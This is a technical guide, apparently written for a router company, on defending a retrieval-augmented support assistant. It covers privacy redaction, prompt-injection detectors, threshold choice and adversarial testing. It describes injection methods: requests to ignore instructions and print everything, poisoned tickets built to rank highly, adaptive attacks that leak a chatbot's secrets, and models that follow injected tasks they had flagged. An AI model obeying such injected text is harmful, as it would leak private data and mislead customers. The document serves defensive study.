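The router company can learn at least as much from the agency's mistakes as from its score. After the second pass, a search for the targeted patterns found no matches, but the assistant later revealed a technician's full name in response to a test question. The program had looked for usernames, so it missed full names in ordinary sentences. Mușetoiu then collected 523 full names from email headers and workflow logs, taking care not to mask local organisations named after rivers and villages that share their names with people.

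Two common Romanian words also got into the list of usernames by accident. For 11 days the program masked them everywhere, damaging about 3,000 chunks, until someone noticed the fault in a retrieved passage. Mușetoiu now treats any supposed username that appears in more than 1,000 tickets as an ordinary word. The router company could count how often each entry on its list causes a redaction, which would expose this kind of mistake on the first day.

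### Users who ask for the hidden text

It takes less work to leave the documents unchanged and tell the generator what not to reveal, but a user can type an instruction to ignore that rule. To prevent this, *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes that if an untrusted person will see the output, the prompt should not contain both unfiltered data and that person's unfiltered words.

SD-RAG redacts text in a separate step before generation. An administrator writes privacy rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of doctors", and the system attaches each rule to the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant chunks and selects the rules that best match. A language model then redacts the chunks without seeing the question. The generator receives the question and the redacted text only after this step, so an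 injected request can reveal only what the redactor left in.

Al Masoud and colleagues compared SD-RAG with a single prompt containing the rules, the original text and the question. The privacy score was the share of relevant rules that the answer satisfied. Completeness measured how well the answer covered the facts that were safe to reveal. The injected request told the generator to ignore its instructions and print everything it had received.

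| Method | Privacy, normal question | Privacy, injected request | Completeness, normal question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules in the generator's prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Separate model rephrases the text | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Separate model replaces sensitive spans | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Replacing spans protected the text best, and an attack barely reduced its score. However, the method still broke about one rule in six on normal questions, made answers less complete, and needs at least one extra model call per question. The test used 20 synthetic articles, two small models and one simple attack. A program scored privacy by searching for telltale words, so it could miss a secret worded differently in the answer.

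SD-RAG protects against malicious instructions typed by the user, but not against those in the documents. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the collection, and acknowledge that a malicious chunk could switch off the redaction. The router company can't make that assumption, because customers write its tickets. It would need to remove injected instructions before passing tickets to this kind of redactor. A pattern or a small name recogniser is safer in this respect because it doesn't follow instructions.

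### People who are recognisable without their names

Removing names and ID numbers may not make a person anonymous. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of people in the United States. Few people share all three details, even though many share any one of them.

The redacted résumés have the same weakness. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately kept the city and state, which do not identify a person on their own, and the employer, which they treated as a business term. But a résumé that lists a forklift operator's city, employer and starting year might describe only one or two people.

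AI systems with web search can often identify people from text even after their names have been removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and removed all personal names. The five best model configurations each correctly identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then masked other named entities in a sample of interviews whose subjects had been identified by models. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

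That second figure includes only people whom a model could identify to begin with, and it counts an attempt as successful if any of several models succeeded. All the subjects had publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so a typical router customer would be much harder to find. A customer whose ticket shows that they are the only vet in a named village would be easier to find. The company could replace the village with its region, or remove the customer's occupation when it has nothing to do with the fault.

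More general text is safer but less useful. When Al Masoud and colleagues answered questions from summaries alone instead of redacted passages, the privacy score rose from 0.74 to 0.81, while completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53.

Search can also reveal whom a redacted document is about. Suppose a user asks what Tom Becker complained about. If the index still holds the original tickets, his name helps the retriever find his ticket. The redactor then removes the name, and the assistant describes an unnamed customer's complaint, but the user can reasonably guess that the customer is Becker. Al Masoud and colleagues give a similar example from a police database and list it as a limitation of redacting after retrieval. Redacting before indexing makes the guess harder because the name no longer affects the search. Access control prevents it by keeping the ticket out of the results.

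### Answers spoiled by too much redaction

A filter that removes too much can make the assistant useless. Many router help pages tell customers to open an address such as 192.168.1.1 in a browser to change their settings. The address looks like sensitive network information, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues use an IP address as an example of a mandatory detail. If the filter removes it, the customer can't follow the instructions. The company should keep a list of public details that the filter must not remove, including its support number and the standard addresses of its routers.

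The evidence on how much redaction harms answers is mixed. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one 75% to 80% of the time. This shows that redaction often made answers worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse. *RedacBench* (2026) found a consistent trade-off between security and usefulness. One very secure method preserved only 37.6% of the non-sensitive information.

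Other tests found that removing such details did little harm. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. When typed placeholders replaced names, dates and places, the best model's score stayed at 0.86 out of 1, although each case contained 86 such details on average. But a model can classify a case without names, whereas a support assistant may need the exact detail the filter removed.

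Filling the gaps in redacted records with plausible invented details doesn't always help either. *CIPHER* (2026) reports an experiment in which doing so raised scores in 12 of 21 combinations of method and subject, lowered them in eight and left one unchanged. Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points for consumer complaints, the closest of the three subjects to support tickets, possibly because the invented names were distracting.

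Invented details can also mislead customers, who may call a realistic fake phone number in an answer, whereas a placeholder such as PHONE_NUMBER_1 shows them that something is missing. Invented details make more sense when the aim is to hide data from the model's provider and the application can restore the real values before anyone reads the answer. *SurrogateShield* reports that Claude could not recover any of the originals in a test of 100 messages with stand-in values.

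The company could also judge each detail separately, as *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) proposes. Its system, TRIP-RAG, weighs the privacy risk of each name or term against its relevance to the document's subject before indexing. In a ticket about a faulty router, this would favour keeping the model and software version, which the next customer needs, and removing the serial number, which matters only to the owner.

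## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

A detector gives the refund ticket a score, and the filter withholds the ticket if that score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also withholds more harmless text. Many released detectors come with a threshold of 0.5, which is just the middle of the scale, so the router company should choose its own.

### What each error costs

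*PromptShield* (2025) reports how Meta's first Prompt Guard detector performed at three thresholds:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99988 | 1.03% | 12.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.80% | 17.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.91% | 22.8% |

Suppose the company runs this detector on a million chunks, 1,000 of them malicious. At the strictest threshold, it catches 128 attacks and wrongly flags about 10,300 harmless chunks, or 80 false alarms per attack caught. Lowering the threshold to 0.999 catches 42 more attacks but adds about 7,700 false alarms, or 183 per extra attack. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds 191 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

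The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If the company thinks a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the strictest threshold is worth using, but lowering it to either of the other two is not. If a miss does as much harm as 200 false alarms, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. An assistant that can issue refunds needs a lower threshold than one that only answers questions, because a successful attack on it does more damage.

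This counting would be unnecessary if the scores were true probabilities. Passing a text that has probability p of being malicious has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and withholding it costs (1 − p) × C_false. The filter should therefore withhold the text when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With costs of 1 and 100, that means any text with a probability above about 0.01.

Real scores are seldom that reliable. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 47,611 texts. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed had an average score of 0.0107, which implies that they were almost certainly harmless. Temperature scaling, which divides a detector's logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples, raised the average to 0.287. However, it did not change the ranking of the texts, and the detector still missed the same attacks at a threshold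 of 0.5.

A detector's score also has to be adjusted for how common attacks are. If the scores are accurate for training data that is half malicious, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text in that data is an attack. When only one ticket in 1,000 is malicious, the same score means odds of 9 × 1/999, which is a probability under 1%.

### When almost every page is harmless

In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, roughly one page in 100,000 carried an injected instruction. Rai's detector, which had a recall of 0.994 and a false positive rate of 0.026 on synthetic test data, would give these results on a million such pages:

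0.994 × 10 ≈ 10 malicious pages flagged

0.026 × 999,990 ≈ 26,000 harmless pages flagged

Only about one flag in 2,600 would be correct. The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and it depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Malicious pages | Attacks caught per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
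| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 26,000 | 0.04% | 2,616 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 994 | 25,974 | 3.7% | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,940 | 25,740 | 28% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 99,400 | 23,400 | 81% | 0.2 |

The last column also helps determine whether automatic blocking is worthwhile. In the first row, blocking does more harm than good unless a successful attack is at least 2,616 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the second row, the attack needs to be only 26 times as harmful.

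*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found the same pattern with a detector that did very well on its own test set. Its precision fell from 89.3% when one text in ten was an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 was.

The false positive rate is uncertain. Rai's figure comes from nine false alarms among 342 harmless passages, so by a standard statistical estimate the true rate on similar text could be from 1.4% to 4.9%, or 14,000 to 49,000 false alarms per million pages.

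The average for the web is also a poor guide to how common malicious text is in a collection that someone is targeting. An attacker who wants to mislead router customers will send tickets to the router company and write them to match common questions, so malicious text can make up a larger share of the retrieved chunks than of the index. If the company receives 10,000 tickets in a month and one attacker wrote 50 of them, Rai's detector would flag about 50 malicious tickets and 259 harmless ones. About one flag in six would be correct, and an employee could reasonably read all the flagged tickets.

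The company should therefore estimate the rate separately for tickets and help pages, and it could use a lower threshold for tickets. Shire and Kim warn that tying the threshold to something an attacker controls, such as the format of a text, may let the attacker evade the detector. It is safer to choose the threshold using the ticketing system's record of who wrote the text.

### How errors add up over a question

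False alarms add up over the chunks retrieved for a question, as they do over the windows of a long document. If each of n harmless chunks has a probability f of being flagged, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each question retrieves ten chunks and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, 9.6% of questions will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At Rai's rate of 2.6% per chunk, 23% of questions will. To keep false alarms to 1% of questions, the rate per chunk has to be about 0.1%.

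Liu's experiments on AI agents can be used to check this formula. The harmless AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs each. An early Protect AI detector flagged 3.5% of the outputs, which would have interrupted 12.4% of the tasks, and the formula predicts about 12%. Its successor flagged 30.1% of outputs and would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks, close to the predicted 71%. On τ-bench, where tasks averaged 2.3 outputs, the newer detector flagged 66.9% of outputs and would have interrupted 80.3% of tasks. The formula predicts 92%, apparently too high because false alarms clustered in the same tasks.

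Clustering is likely in a RAG system too, because the retriever fetches popular chunks repeatedly. A false alarm on the main refunds page would affect nearly every refund question, while one on an old ticket might affect nobody. The company should therefore count how often the filter withholds harmless chunks from real questions, as well as how many chunks in the index it flags.

### Replacing the pages that the filter withholds

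*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, describes a filter with an explicit limit on false alarms. It scores each retrieved page before the generator receives it, using three signals:

- r, the retriever's relevance score for the page
- a, signs that someone built the page to rank highly, such as repeated search terms or text copied from another document
- i, how closely the wording resembles an instruction

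The score is

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets b and the five weights. The last two terms allow signs of manipulation or instructions to count differently on highly relevant pages.

Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of 154 questions. They looked for the value that caught the most malicious pages while quarantining no more than 0.5% of harmless ones. They chose 0.973853, which caught 80.4% of the malicious pages and wrongly quarantined 0.498% of the harmless ones.

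When the filter withholds a page, it substitutes the next acceptable one from the retriever's top 100, so the generator still receives ten pages. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than it would if the page were not replaced. However, the replacement can also be malicious if the attacker's page ranked just below the top ten.

The main test used 300 new questions and 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each question, the researchers made four malicious pages. One had search terms packed into the title, one opened with a summary written for that question, one copied a relevant abstract, and one had search terms in hidden metadata. They tried three retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords; latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that matches related words; and a hybrid of the two.

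| Retriever | Malicious page in the top ten, no filter | Malicious page in the top ten, with filter | Harmless pages quarantined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 94.08% | 15.83% | 0.59% |
| Hybrid | 91.58% | 15.08% | 0.62% |
| LSA | 84.50% | 13.75% | 0.65% |

The filter hardly affected the ranking of harmless pages. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the largest drop was from 0.6602 to 0.6584, with BM25.

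The false positive rate exceeded the 0.5% limit with all three retrievers. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many harmless pages they used to set the threshold, so it is unclear whether chance or a difference in the data caused this. Their method also leaves almost no margin, because it sets the threshold for a rate just below the limit. A company that needs to stay below 0.5% should aim for a lower rate, perhaps 0.3%. At 0.59% per page, about 6% of questions would have at least one harmless page in their top ten replaced, if errors were independent.

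Combining the signals seems to help. A filter that used only signs of manipulation reduced exposure to 14.36% on average but lowered ranking quality by 0.111. One that used only instruction-like wording barely affected the ranking but left exposure at 41.69%. The combined filter reduced exposure to 14.89% and lowered ranking quality by only 0.0014. But the filters had different false positive rates, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from the two extra terms in the formula.

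Some instructions were much harder to stop than others. With the hybrid retriever, question-like requests about the sentiment of a text still reached the top ten 50.0% of the time, and conversational requests 47.6% of the time. The same four page designs appeared in training and testing, and nobody adapted the pages to evade the filter, so the averages probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

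### Why lower exposure may not mean fewer hijacks

Exposure means that a malicious page reached the generator. A hijack also requires the generator to follow the page's instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure hijacks in 104 cases with two small language models and two versions of the prompt. The filter removed the malicious page in 83 cases, but there were no confirmed hijacks even without the filter, so the test couldn't show a reduction.

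Attacks that get past a filter may also be more effective than those it stops. In an invented example, 940 malicious pages reach a generator without a filter. The generator follows the instructions in 2% of the 840 blunt pages and 40% of the 100 that read like ordinary questions, which makes about 57 hijacks. Adding a filter lets through only 108 of the blunt pages and 50 of the question-like ones, leaving about 22 hijacks. The filter reduces the number of malicious pages reaching the generator by 83%, but the number of hijacks by only 61%.

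A model can detect an injected instruction and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), 15 models first checked web pages for injected instructions, then separately carried out tasks using the same pages. When a model followed an injected instruction, it had flagged the page in the earlier check 74% of the time. Withholding the flagged pages would have prevented most of these hijacks, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step.

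### Harmless text with suspicious words

Words such as "ignore" and "override" are common in attacks, but they also appear in ordinary questions, such as whether it is safe to ignore an orange light on a router. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure how often such words cause false alarms.

Comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts identified words that were unusually common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining trigger words to write 339 harmless prompts, split equally among those containing one, two and three trigger words. The prompts then went through another model check and a manual review.

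| Detector | NotInject prompts correctly passed | Attacks caught in other tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |

The first four rows are the open injection detectors available in October 2024, and all scored below 60%. Every prompt in the test is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%, and Li and Liu's comparison with 50% for random guessing means little. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100% but misses most attacks.

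To reduce trigger-word errors in InjecGuard, their own detector, Li and Liu gave an early version every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so anything it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples containing the flagged words, and retrained the detector from scratch with these added to the training data. Its NotInject score rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new examples raised the NotInject score only to 68.1%.

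These results conflict with those of Kholkar and Ahuja, in which InjecGuard misclassified almost every attack and almost every harmless prompt in five of six applications. Reversing its answers there would make it nearly perfect, so mixed-up labels are a likely explanation, and those figures should not count against InjecGuard.

There are better reasons to doubt that the remedy is enough. The same language model wrote both the extra training examples and the NotInject prompts, which probably made the test easier. Liu found that PIGuard, which gave the same score as InjecGuard on every input tested, wrongly flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

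Shire and Kim tested a similar remedy by adding 419 harmless examples with security-related language to the training data of a DeBERTa detector. On harmless prompts they had constructed in a similar style, the false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Changing the number of added examples made no clear difference. The router company should therefore collect real help pages and tickets that contain trigger words instead of asking a language model to invent them.

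In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published NotInject results for newer models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Each column covers 113 prompts:

| Model | False positives, one trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
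| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

These low rates are less impressive than they look because all seven are content-safety models, which are unlikely to flag a harmless question for containing the word "ignore". The experiment didn't measure whether they catch injected instructions.

*BrowseSafe++* tested current frontier models as detectors on web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate among them, at 3.8% to 4.8% depending on the page format. A small trained detector, with 0.8 billion parameters, had rates from 1.4% to 7.4% and a better balance of precision and recall than any of the general models. Even a 1.4% rate would mean about 14,000 false alarms per million harmless chunks.

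### When no threshold is good enough

Changing the threshold helps only if most attacks score higher than most harmless texts. In Shire and Kim's test, about a third of the harmless prompts scored above 0.9, so raising the threshold moderately would not have cleared them. They tried every threshold on three types of detector. None kept false positives on the real security-related prompts to 10% while maintaining strong overall detection, and the best still flagged 22.6% of those prompts.

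*Confidently Wrong* reports an even clearer failure by Protect AI's classifier on two sets of indirect attacks. The classifier scored harmless documents so high that only the maximum threshold of 1.0 kept false positives to 1%. At that threshold, it missed 98.3% of the attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other. The scores of a language model judge in the same study did separate attacks from harmless text, but its threshold was in the wrong place, which is an easier problem to fix.

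The company can tell these problems apart by scoring some planted attacks and some of its own harmless chunks. If a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless chunk only about half the time, the company needs a different detector or new training data.

### Borderline cases

A filter that sends doubtful texts to a reviewer needs a lower threshold for passing texts and an upper one for blocking them. Lan and colleagues give an example that assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review. If the scores were true probabilities and the reviewer never made mistakes, the expected loss would be lowest if the filter passed texts with an attack probability below 0.005, blocked those above 0.5 and sent the rest to the reviewer.

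In their experiment, neither condition held. The reviewer was GPT-5.5, a language model, with a very cautious threshold that had flagged 98.6% of harmless texts in an earlier calibration. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each detector had to send over 91.8% of all inputs to this reviewer, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones.

The share of inputs sent for review is a poor guide to the router company's workload, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. With that mix and those costs, blocking everything would have cost about 0.12 per input, compared with 1.35 to 1.39 for the tested systems. The result still shows that a reviewer who flags almost everything can't make up for a weak detector.

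Human review is practical if the borderline range is narrow. If the company receives 10,000 tickets a month and an employee spends two minutes on each of the 1% sent for review, the work takes a little over three hours a month. Reviewing 26,000 flagged chunks from the whole index at the same speed would take about 870 hours. The employee might also stop reading carefully after hundreds of harmless tickets, so the company could include a few known test attacks to see whether the employee catches them.

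### Choosing, recording and revising the threshold

The router company could set its threshold as follows:

1. Set a limit on false alarms that reflects the cost of each error, and convert it to a rate per chunk. If no more than 1% of questions should lose a harmless chunk and each question uses four, the limit is about 0.25% per chunk.

2. Collect harmless chunks from the company's own tickets and help pages, cleaned and split exactly as in the index. Other people's data can be badly misleading. In *Confidently Wrong*, Prompt Guard 2 missed anywhere from 1.3% to 100% of the same harmful indirect attacks, depending on which harmless documents the author used to set a 1% false positive rate.

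3. Score the chunks and place the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it, a method that *UniGuardian* (2025) also proposes. With 10,000 chunks and a limit of 0.25%, 25 should be above the threshold. Someone should read the highest-scoring chunks first, in case a real attack is among them. With only 25 chunks above the line, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.36%.

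4. Keep the threshold fixed and measure the false positive rate on a second set of chunks. Liu chose thresholds on the same harmless texts used for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. If the rate is too high, as in *SearchInject*, the company should aim for a lower limit and check again with new chunks.

5. Choose the lower threshold according to how many tickets employees have time to review. They should also read a random sample of the tickets that scored below it.

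6. Record both thresholds with the date, the detector version, the cleaning and chunking settings, the test chunks, the number of errors and the assumed costs. A later employee can then tell whether the reasons for the choice still apply.

7. Repeat the process whenever the detector, the text processing or the kind of document changes. An old threshold may be useless even for a retrained version of the same detector. When Shire and Kim trained one model five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

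The company should also track the share of tickets flagged each week. A sudden rise could come from an attack, or from a new router whose owners write about unfamiliar faults. Someone could also send harmless tickets full of trigger words to pressure the company into raising the threshold. An employee should therefore read a sample of the newly flagged tickets before anyone changes the threshold.

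## Testing the filter and judging what it can be trusted with

The router company chose its threshold using harmless text, so it still doesn't know how many attacks will get through or what they will do. To find out, it needs to test the filter on its own documents, with kinds of attack the detector hasn't seen, and follow each attack through to the customer's answer.

### Planting attacks in a copy of the index

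For the harmless half of the test, the company can reuse the tickets and help pages it set aside to check its threshold. Ordinary prose would be a poor substitute because a detector's false-positive rate can vary widely with the type of text. In Liu's comparison, the Protect AI detector flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

To get the malicious examples, the company can copy its index, plant attacks in some of the copied tickets, and run the same questions on both versions. Any chunk that differs from its clean counterpart contains planted text. Liu labelled tool outputs this way because searching for the exact words of an attack missed some attacks after the software had rearranged the line breaks. A PDF extractor could cause the same problem.

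The planted attacks should cover every language that customers use and every file type that the company indexes. They should go through the real extraction software, since an instruction that the detector would catch in plain text may reach it in pieces from a Word file. The company should also report the detection rate for each language and file type separately. If the filter catches 95% of 900 English attacks and 40% of 100 Turkish ones, the overall rate is 89.5%, but an attacker could get past the filter more than half the time by writing in Turkish.

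The filter also needs a separate test on long documents. In a comparison by Zou and colleagues, two other detectors had the same weakness as DataSentinel. They flagged 71% to 99% of harmless long texts but at most 5% of the harmless texts in any collection of short ones.

The number of attacks in a test limits how low a miss rate it can establish. If a filter misses none of n independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A filter that catches all 300 attacks in a test could therefore still miss about 1% of attacks in general. If those 300 attacks are variations on ten templates, the evidence is much weaker, because the filter may treat all the variations of a template alike.

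### Why familiar templates inflate scores

Suppose a developer writes ten attack templates, fills each with 100 different requests and splits the 1,000 results at random into training and test sets. Nearly every test attack then has close variants in the training set, so the detector can score well by recognising the templates. Shire and Kim avoid this by keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of a source text in the same set.

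Even that doesn't remove quirks that come from how each collection was assembled. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured their effect by training detectors on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless text, leaving out one collection at a time and testing on it. The detectors read a language model's internal activations, as PIShield does. With random splits, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 99.6% of the time. When the test collection was left out of training, this fell to 91.2%.

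Some drops were much larger than that average. On a collection of harmless Enron emails, the false positive rate was 0.8% when the detector had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. On a collection of attacks against password-guarding chatbots, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The figures in each pair come from different samples, so the gaps are approximate. One explanation is that the detectors partly learned to recognise the collections. A separate classifier could identify a text's source from the same activations 89.1% of the time, and most of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so knowing a text's source was often enough to label it correctly.

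The company can check a test set for overlap with other data before trusting it. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes an audit that admits a source only if at most 5% of it shares long word sequences with other data and at most 5% nearly duplicates other data in meaning. The second check matters because AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, had little word-for-word overlap but about 15% near-duplicates.

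The company should also withhold whole families of attack from training. It could start with the six ways of constructing an attack that Damianakis and Psounis describe, such as changing the attack's apparent source or the reason given for obeying. It could train on four, test on the other two and then rotate. The withheld families should include some that benchmarks neglect, because attackers in one public competition favoured those. The training data of a released detector is often secret, so the safest way to test one is to write new attacks and keep them private.

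### Flagged, kept out, obeyed, harmful

Reports on filters often use "success" for four different outcomes: the detector flags the attack, the filter keeps it out of the prompt, the generator does not follow it, or the attack does no harm. In a hypothetical test of 200 planted tickets, each paired with a question meant to retrieve it, the success figure is different for each outcome.

The detector flags 160 tickets. The filter withholds 150 of these and passes ten borderline ones with a warning label. Of the 40 tickets that the detector misses, the retriever ranks 20 too low to use. The other 20 and the ten labelled tickets enter prompts, and the generator follows the malicious instructions in nine of these 30. A check on the finished answer removes the attacker's web address in six cases, and customers receive it in the other three.

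| Outcome counted as success | Tickets | Success figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| The detector flagged the attack | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| The attack stayed out of the prompt | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| The generator did not obey | 191 of 200 | 95.5% |
| No customer received the address | 197 of 200 | 98.5% |

All four figures are correct, but the last three include the effects of the retriever, the generator and the answer check as well as the filter. To isolate the filter's contribution, the company has to repeat the test with the filter switched off. If the generator then follows the instructions in 24 of the tickets, the filter prevented 15 of 24 hijacks, or 62.5%.

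*TriFleetRCA* (2026) shows how much this comparison can change a result. It describes a system that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. Its filter kept a poisoned repair guide out of the prompt in all 80 analyses. With the filter off, the guide entered the prompt in all 20 analyses, but the model never followed it. The paper acknowledges that the filter prevented nothing in this setting. Still, 20 runs are too few to call the model safe, because it could follow the guide in as many as 14% of analyses.

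Other studies measure an earlier stage of the attack. Shire and Kim deliberately count an attack as successful once it gets past the detector, and *SearchInject* measured a large drop in exposure but had no confirmed hijacks to prevent. Both are reasonable ways to study a detector or filter, but neither shows how many customers will be harmed.

### When the attacker can try again

A fixed test set contains attacks written without seeing the filter, and a detector's developers may have trained on similar ones. It also allows the attacker only one try per attack. Against a filter with 95% recall, an attacker who sends 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

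*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of test on AI agents in AgentDojo. The researchers tried seven published defences against a set of fixed attacks and against six programs that revise an attack based on the agent's responses. They took the highest success rate of each kind of attack against each defence, then averaged these rates across defences. With the model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for revised ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for revised attacks than for fixed ones.

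Those averages mix two sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Some of the increase may come from that choice. A fairer method is to compare each defence with no defence on the same cases, using the average over all the attacks instead of the highest. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

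| Defence | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it produced no net reduction in successful adaptive attacks. Prompt Guard also lost most of its effect against adaptive attacks. Even in the fixed test, both detectors reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed, from 44.5% without a defence to 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with Prompt Guard. A pipeline test should therefore count correct answers as well as successful attacks.

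The two strongest defences in the table train the generator instead of filtering its input. RETA, which He and colleagues developed, teaches the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The most successful adaptive attack against it worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%), so that attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. In some of the failures, the model described the injected task as untrusted and then carried it out.

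*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports that attacks adapted to each target defeated most of the 12 published defences tested. It still describes detectors as useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That agrees with the table, where PIGuard did very well against attackers who didn't adapt.

Some developers report that their defences, including RETA and PIShield, hold up against adaptive attacks. PIShield caught at least 98% of the attacks optimised against it, but MINE let through almost a quarter on long texts. Good results depend on how hard the testers tried, and developers have little reason to keep attacking their own defence until it breaks. Nasr and colleagues argue that failing to break a defence never proves it robust. I would give more weight to tests by outsiders who report how many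 attempts they made.

The router company can run a modest version of this test. An employee who knows how the filter works could spend a week revising planted tickets in the copied index, recording each attempt and whether the generator followed the ticket's instructions. The company should report these results separately from those of the fixed test, because an average of the two would not show how well the filter works against either kind of attacker.

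### Nine ways to protect three secrets

The length of an adaptive test also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secrets, such as a database access code, in its standing instructions. A second system sent it ten attacks per round and used the responses to improve the next ten. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1 and treated 0.9 as a critical leak. Revealing all three secrets was enough to reach that score.

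| Configuration | Critical leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | Within 25 rounds |
| Pattern rules and a language model screening the input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the chatbot's instructions | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Explicit priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| All defences except the output check | None in 500 rounds |
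| Output check alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | None in 500 rounds |

The input filter was the first defence to fail, but a 25-round test would have been too short to show it. The output check is ordinary code that compares each response with the chatbot's instructions and blocks any that repeats part of them. The two configurations that included this check leaked nothing in three runs each. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) Without the output check, the other defences together let 23 of 5,000 attacks reveal something. The highest score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret, so these defences were much stronger together than separately.

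This is good evidence for checking output in application code, but the perfect score may overstate the protection. The output check and the scoring program both searched for exact text, so a response that encoded a secret could get past the check and still count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. The paper also recommends Swept AI, which sells testing tools and employs most of them. All the attacks were direct, typed by a user, and the test measured only leaked secrets and instructions.

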